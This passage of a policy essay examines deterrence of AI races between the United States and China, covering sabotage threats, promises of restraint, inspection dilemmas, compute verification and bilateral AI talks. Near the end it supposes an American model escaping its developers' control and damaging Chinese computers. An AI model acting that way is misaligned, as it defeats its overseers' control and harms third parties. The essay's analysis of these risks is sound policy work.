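Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a vague threat can work when the person committing the act can easily tell that it is forbidden. Someone who shuts down a country's electricity knows that it is an attack, but engineers training a better programming model may not know that a foreign government sees their work as a bid for dominance.

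MIRI warns that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years, and say that states could agree on an earlier limit if it proved faster. But an earlier limit would lose some of the attraction of a late trigger, which was that ordinary AI work could go on undisturbed.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Disrupting an AI project is easier than ending it. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and a government can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr says, as he did in a RAND commentary with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the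 other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

The RAND commentary also argued that the threat might fail to deter a state even if sabotage worked. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so the threat leaves the state with little more to lose by trying. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If the rival is sure to attack and sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the state still expects to gain 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. It would give up only if sabotage succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. If the attack also did 30 worth of damage to the rest of the country, the state would expect to lose 20 and would give up.

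A threat can deter a state through denial, which makes an action likely to fail, or through punishment, which harms the state even if the action succeeds. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, because denial would not be reliable enough against a state that thinks its survival is at stake. Punishment is more likely than denial to lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, which slows it down. If it protects its project and refuses all talks, its rivals learn something about its intentions. But a state that only feared theft or sabotage would protect its project too. Treating protection as proof of aggression repeats Acheson's reasoning about Soviet objections to NATO.

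### Accepting the risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney think the victim could deter the sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might well prefer risking American domination later to risking nuclear war now. The attacker would also have trouble justifying the attack, because most people now see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage.

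Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The escalation ladder should also help, because a state can show it is serious with small attacks before it risks large ones. Delaney thinks this matters for China, which has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

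The American response is just as hard to predict. Delaney expects most voters to care far more about avoiding a world war than about dominating China. China could make it easier for the United States to back down by limiting its own AI work at the same time, and an American president could present the slowdown as a safety measure. But politicians who called the slowdown surrender might win the argument. Sabotage might also unite Americans behind the project more effectively than its backers could, much as Israel's 1981 raid seems to have strengthened Iraq's commitment to a bomb.

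### Hiding and hurrying

As in Debs and Monteiro's argument, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can keep the peace only if rivals can see the project. But when visible progress provokes an attack, the builder has a reason to hide the project or finish it faster.

Suppose that a careful AI project takes 12 months, with a 10 per cent risk of an accident at the end, and a hurried one takes 6 months, with a 30 per cent risk. Without a threat of attack, the careful project is the better choice, because it succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 70. Now suppose that a rival has a 5 per cent chance each month of attacking and ending the project. The careful project then has a 54 per cent chance of lasting the year and a 49 per cent chance of succeeding. The hurried one has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding, so the threat makes rushing the slightly better choice.

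The builder might instead spread the work across secret sites. If this takes 18 months but cuts the risk of attack to 1 per cent a month, a careful project succeeds 75 per cent of the time, so hiding is best. The threat has slowed the project by six months, as Hendrycks and Khoja would hope, but the rival can no longer see the project and has to guess. A builder whose project is too large to hide will hurry, so the threat triples the risk of an accident. Mazarr gives another reason to hurry, since whoever reaches superintelligence before the attack may be able to prevent it.

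A clear limit on what will trigger an attack can persuade the builder to accept a smaller project. Suppose that the rival attacks only if the builder uses more than an agreed amount of computing power or turns inspectors away, and that it then has a 40 per cent chance of attacking each month. Racing openly then succeeds at most 3 per cent of the time. If a smaller project within the limit is safe from attack and worth half as much as full success, the builder will choose it over racing openly. The builder will still be tempted by a secret project if inspectors are unlikely to find it. But inspectors don't have to be very good to deter this, because hiding stops being worthwhile once the chance of being discovered and attacked is a little over 3 per cent a month.

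The limit works only if a builder who obeys it is safe from attack. If the rival still had a 5 per cent chance of attacking the smaller project each month for a year, that project would be worth only 0.27, and the builder would be better off hiding. So the state making the threat must also credibly promise not to attack a builder who complies.

MIRI wants limits of this kind on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, set much earlier than an intelligence recursion. Outsiders can see factories and large buildings far more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. However, everyone would go without some of the benefits of advanced AI. A limit on the size of each data centre could also encourage builders to use many smaller ones, so it would be safer to count all of a country's chips.

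AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Securing a project against sabotage makes it even harder to watch. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and interfere without using missiles, and should build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. *Against racing to AGI* warns of a dangerously unstable situation if projects can resist every other kind of sabotage and only the threat of missile attack remains. But a data centre open to Chinese spies is probably open to other thieves too, and a government may be unwilling to leave its most powerful technology exposed to reassure a rival.

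### Exercises, plans and a first attack

Nobody has tried MAIM, so most of the evidence about how governments would behave comes from games. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides still made progress, but more slowly, and MIRI's author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage or even missile strikes halted AI development. This resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's model. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes another game, in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying a transformative system.

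RAND's Day After AGI exercises take participants through simulated crises involving AI. In the one about a Chinese lead, participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. RAND's separate research on preventive attack, quoted by Import AI, similarly finds the risk of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the lead to last. Players in a game risk nothing by attacking, so the exercise results are better evidence about which beliefs make force attractive than about how often governments would use it.

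In August 2026 CNAS recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, the report suggested military strikes and critics widely called this reckless. The recommendation is for an exercise, which might well persuade officials that strikes were a bad idea. But a Chinese official who read only the headline could conclude that CNAS had proposed strikes, and planning of this kind is hard to tell apart from preparation. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets there first, which would be a much less dangerous way to catch up.

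States may be more willing to attack data centres once they are at war. Iran reportedly struck data centres in Gulf states in March 2026, but it was already fighting the United States and Israel, so the strikes are weak evidence about what a government would do in peacetime. Most attacks on nuclear sites also came in wartime. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on AI facilities in America would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

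### Averting an attack

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways a builder can avert an attack. The first is denial, which means hardening or concealing its facilities, or making them easier to replace, so that an attack looks unlikely to work. The second is to threaten punishment. The third is to reassure the rival, by being open about its work or sharing the technology, so that leaving the project alone looks better than attacking it.

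Punishment requires the builder to know who attacked. The source of a large missile strike would soon be clear, but the source of a cyberattack, an assassination or a fire at a power station might never be known. Suppose a secret attack is worth 20 to the attacker and retaliation would mean a loss of 50. The threat of retaliation deters the attacker only if it thinks the builder has more than a 40 per cent chance of identifying it. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. A third country might then sabotage an American project and lead Washington to blame China.

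Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the fear of sabotage can discourage a builder no matter who carries it out. That may be true, but poor attribution is a problem for the escalation ladder, in which a small attack is supposed to warn the builder that it has gone too far. If the builder thinks the damage was an accident, or blames the wrong country, it has received no warning, and the next step up the ladder will look like the start of a war.

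Mazarr proposes relying mainly on denial and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each would watch the other closely. Each would also make its own AI industry and infrastructure harder to disable, partly by dispersing and hiding them. Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience at the centre of their strategy. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace held then because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal policy.

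Mazarr's alternative of hiding and dispersing facilities makes them safer from attack, but a state secretly racing for dominance would do the same. Mazarr can accept this because he expects AI to advance gradually, which would give a rival time to notice a growing gap and respond. If AI advanced suddenly, these precautions would mostly protect whoever was ahead, and the rival would have to rely on the leader's promise not to use its advantage.

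## Whether a state that gains the upper hand can promise restraint

If one country gains a decisive lead in AI, its rivals will have to rely on its promise not to use that lead against them. Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do beforehand to make such a promise believable. Under their proposal, the United States would promise only not to threaten another country's survival, and would not have to slow down or give up its lead. They argue that this would serve American interests by making a preventive attack less likely.

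A promise of restraint faces two problems. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem: a penalty that restrains a government today may not restrain it once it is much stronger. Losing a trillion dollars would deter almost any government now, but might matter little to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the government's aims may change. China might be sure that the current American president has no wish to dominate it, but still worry that the next one will, or that overwhelming power would change the current one's aims.

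### Four kinds of costly signal

An aggressive government can declare peaceful intentions as easily as a restrained one, so a rival has little reason to believe words alone. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification to examine four kinds of costly signal. These differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects that cost.

| | Cost is the same whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
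|---|---|---|
| **State pays now** | Sunk cost, such as building a military base abroad | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that the state gets back if it keeps its promise |
| **State pays later** | Instalment cost, such as maintaining the base | Tying hands, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

Their appendix compares these signals in a simple game. State A will soon have a decisive advantage. Using it against State B would gain A V<sub>D</sub> if A is aggressive and nothing if A is restrained. B does not know which kind of state A is. B can attack now, in which case each side loses c, or wait. If B waits and A uses its advantage, B loses V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than c.

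Suppose V<sub>D</sub> is 50, V<sub>B</sub> is 100 and c is 10, and B will attack unless A pays a sunk cost to show its good intentions. A restrained A will pay up to 10, because paying more would be worse than war. An aggressive A will pay up to 60, because it avoids a war that would cost it 10 and later gains 50. An aggressive A will therefore pay any sum that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from the payment. Instalment costs fail to separate the two types for the same reason.

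Tying hands can work because A pays only if it breaks its promise. If breaking it would cost 30, an aggressive A would still come out 20 ahead, so it would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then attack. If breaking it would cost at least 50, A has nothing to gain. The promise holds when

V<sub>D</sub> ≤ m,

where m is the cost of breaking it. B still doesn't know whether A is aggressive, but it no longer needs to know. A deposit works in the same way if A loses it by breaking the promise.

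In one special case, a signal can reveal that a state is aggressive. Suppose an aggressive A would lose 20 by leaving its advantage unused, because it fears that B will catch up. If the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 60, A does better to refuse to make it and accept a war in which it loses 10. The refusal reveals that A is aggressive but doesn't prevent the war.

It is hard to find a penalty for breaking a promise of restraint that is larger than what a country might gain by dominating the world. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefit, and other countries may no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest think deposits are more likely to work. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize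 or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive state could wait until an ordinary deposit was returned before breaking its promise, but the chips could stay abroad indefinitely. The chips would still have to be worth more than dominance, and a state strong enough to break the promise might also be strong enough to take them back.

They also suggest measures that a government could adopt sooner. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and demand faster reports on covert operations. AI developers could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Each measure would make the promise a little harder to break. But the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025, so a Chinese official might not put much trust in a consultation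 rule.

### Removing the option

The United States could instead try to make itself unable to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to even if the government orders it. If a rival could be certain of this, it would not need to worry about American intentions.

No developer can yet make a model refuse reliably. A rival would also need to check the systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each model pass its limits on to the next, but they might then be unable to correct a mistake in those limits.

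Limits on weapons raise similar difficulties. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only after the other side has attacked. The owner might trigger such a weapon by faking an attack, and an enemy might prevent it from detecting a real one. A missile that switches itself off in a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it only has to track its own location. But the rival would still have to worry about every weapon without such a limit. Patell and Guest accept that no American government is likely to agree to such measures today.

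### How much a rival has to believe

A rival deciding whether to attack does not need complete reassurance. In the example, B loses 10 by attacking and 100 if A exploits its advantage, so B should wait as long as it thinks the chance of being exploited is below 10 per cent. Patell and Guest point out that a real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would get one, and whether it would use it.

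Suppose B puts each of these three chances at 50 per cent, given the ones before, and will attack if the combined chance is above 10 per cent. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, so B attacks. If modest measures persuade B that the chance of A using its advantage is only 35 per cent, the combined chance falls to 8.75 per cent and B waits. If B had been certain that A would get a decisive advantage, A would have had to persuade B that the chance of A using it was below 10 per cent. A's promise may also need to last only a few years if B expects to catch up.

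The same limit applies to changes in A's aims. If there is a chance p that a restrained government will become aggressive, B waits only if p ≤ c/V<sub>B</sub>, which is again 10 per cent. This assumes the new leaders would gain enough from dominance to break the promise despite the penalty. If the penalty would restrain them too, the chance of such a change does not affect B's decision.

Powell's condition for preventive war supports the claim that partial trust can be enough. In the earlier AI example, the rising state could, from the second round onward, take the whole territory without damage. Suppose it promises to demand no more than it could have won by force before the shift. If a war now would destroy four-fifths of the territory's value, the declining state should wait if it sees even a 5 per cent chance that the promise will hold. If war would destroy only a fifth, it should wait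 only if that chance is above about 67 per cent. Between nuclear powers, even a doubtful promise could therefore help prevent a war. It would do less to prevent secret sabotage, which would harm the attacker much less than war. If c were 2 in Patell and Guest's game, B would attack at a 2 per cent chance of being exploited.

In Powell's model, a declining state fights to avoid worse terms, not destruction. A dominant United States could keep a promise not to threaten China's survival and still dictate terms over Taiwan or trade, and China might fight to prevent that. A promise of restraint would therefore have to cover future demands as well as survival. Such a promise would be much harder to define, and no great power is likely to give up all the influence its strength would bring.

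The uncertainty may also shrink. If AI progress convinced B that there was a 90 per cent chance that a decisive advantage was possible, and that A was 90 per cent likely to get it, the combined chance in the example would rise to 28 per cent even after A's reassurances. Measures that had kept the peace for years would no longer be enough.

### Why inspections can prevent agreement

States could avoid relying on promises about how they will use a technology by agreeing to limit it and checking that the other side complies. But arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors sent to check compliance could also learn things that would help their government plan an attack, as Saddam Hussein feared before 2003. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors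 in.

An agreement therefore needs inspections that are thorough enough to deter cheating but do not make an attack too attractive. In a simplified version of their model, suppose a secret programme costs a state 1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a weapon worth 50. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 4 a year, before counting any damage to the agreement. The agreement is worth 10 to the state, which loses this if inspectors catch it cheating or if the programme succeeds and so reveals the weapon. The state will comply if inspectors have at least a one in three chance of catching it each year.

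Now suppose the agreement is worth 20 to the inspecting state, and the value of attacking rises steadily from 10 with no inspections to 30 with perfect ones. The inspecting state will keep the agreement if its inspectors have no more than an even chance of catching a cheat. Inspections can therefore work if that chance is between a third and a half. If the weapon were worth 80, inspectors would need at least a two-thirds chance of catching a cheat, so no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

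Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. This modifies Debs and Monteiro's explanation of how a hidden programme can lead to war. The builder could end the secrecy by admitting inspectors, but it may refuse because its rival cannot promise not to misuse what the inspectors learn. The inspecting side therefore has a commitment problem too.

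Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain resisted them for fear of exposing weaknesses in its own forces. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is easier to manage when a weapon is large, slow to build and kept away from other secrets. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to enforce than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would make less difference.

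### Military AI and the "dead zone"

AI is a poor candidate for arms control by these standards. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" where military and civilian uses look alike and are spread across much of the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's army, but inspectors of an AI model might need to see its code, its training data and what people use it for, and so learn both commercial and military secrets. AI may also make other weapons harder to identify. For example, a cargo ship that needs no crew could carry missiles without looking much different.

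Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose keeping military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI itself. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and require military systems to run on separate networks, use special chips or carry watermarks that others can verify. Countries that refused would not get the members' most advanced military AI.

Governments have separated similar technologies before, though for other reasons. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. They later moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while their space programmes kept launching liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Companies might cooperate to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from markets. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention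 when exclusion could have cost it $600 million a year.

A watermark can show that a system is military, but a state with something to hide would leave it off, so inspectors would still have to look for unmarked systems. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that the cartel could work only if reaching AGI first did not give a state a massive advantage in attacking its rivals. They expect the leading countries to stay close together. Their plan might reduce suspicion in that case, but it offers little help if one country is about to pull far ahead.

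### Verifying computing power

It may be easier to check how much computing power a country uses to train its models. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance. The agreement would give warning without limiting AI's abilities. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and operators could keep records that are hard to alter. A joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Chips could also use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without revealing the details.

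Even records of chip use could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how often its laboratories run experiments. AI makes it easier both to detect a forbidden run in these records and to extract secrets from them. Daley argues that better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder, because the inspected state restricts what it provides and the other side asks for more to compensate.

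Daley's main technical requirement is that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from other information, and that the inspected state can check what the inspectors collect and keep. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a determined government. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one proposed family of chips with built-in, enforceable limits would take several years to develop.

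Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of chips, and a model can gain abilities by using more computing power after training. Timing also matters, because if inspectors find a secret training run only after the developers have finished and copied the model, it is too late to stop it.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither figure was a scientific finding. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement could not be verified. Daley's proposal also assumes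 that both countries want warning, but a leading country that expected its advantage to be permanent would have little reason to give any.

### Sharing, balance and resilience

A leading state could also make it less harmful to come second. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues mentions joint AI development and exchanges of technology. As in the earlier examples of early deployment, both sides have more reason to be careful when losing is less harmful. But the winner may stop sharing once it no longer fears the loser. Mueller thinks that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, but this restrains the side that receives them more than the side that gives them. The winner cannot take back knowledge it has shared, but the rival may use that knowledge to build weapons.

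Keeping the two countries' capabilities balanced would prevent the shift in power, so neither would have to promise restraint afterwards. This resembles the bargains Chadefaux describes. Patell and Guest mention chips with built-in limits as one way to hold back a country that would otherwise pull ahead. But the leader would have to give up some of its lead, and the two sides would have to agree on how to measure that lead. If AI speeds up its own development, a gap too small for inspectors to notice could become very large within a year or two. Mazarr wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind. That goal is easier to accept, but it would not reassure a China that was already behind.

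Frelinger and Mueller's proposed AGI Rideout strategy does not depend on a rival's promises. The United States would adopt the resilience and military countermeasures already described and try to keep as many options open as possible whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when changes in the two superpowers' forces made their nuclear rivalry more stable.

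Resilience could also reduce the motive for an attack. In Patell and Guest's game, if B halved the harm that A's advantage could do, from 100 to 50, it could tolerate a 20 per cent chance of being exploited instead of 10 per cent. This matters most for the state that is behind. If China were confident that its nuclear forces would survive whatever AI made possible, it would have less reason to attack American data centres, so the United States could be safer if China had a secure second strike. American governments sometimes reasoned this way in the Cold War, when they designed nuclear forces for stability even though this made them less able to win a nuclear war.

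The best objection to relying on resilience is that a country can prepare only for weapons it can foresee, and AI may produce ones it can't. Protection is also expensive, because an attacker can strike whatever is left exposed. Mueller adds that private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist paying for it. Resilience can also conflict with reassurance, because a country that is very hard to attack may look more dangerous to a rival that was counting on being able to stop it.

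### American and Chinese talks

President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, so the dialogue's title does not mean that the talks are only about AI far beyond human ability.

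On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

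The channel could help with the kind of misreading that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe. If an American model escaped its developers' control and damaged Chinese computers, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating the damage as an attack. But Beijing might not believe the warning, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. Shared testing methods could reduce the risk of accidents without either country revealing how powerful its best models are.

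Neither measure would stop a country from exploiting a lead. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic assurances as weak evidence of intentions, but think that regular talks can show whether a rival is becoming alarmed and help the two sides work towards stronger commitments. The talks also have the problem that Coe and Vaynman identify. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a reason to say little even as it gives Washington a reason to take part.

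A new leader may abandon a predecessor's promises. But according to New Books Network, Vaynman argues in her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty that political change creates can also make arms control possible. For now, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of incidents. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.
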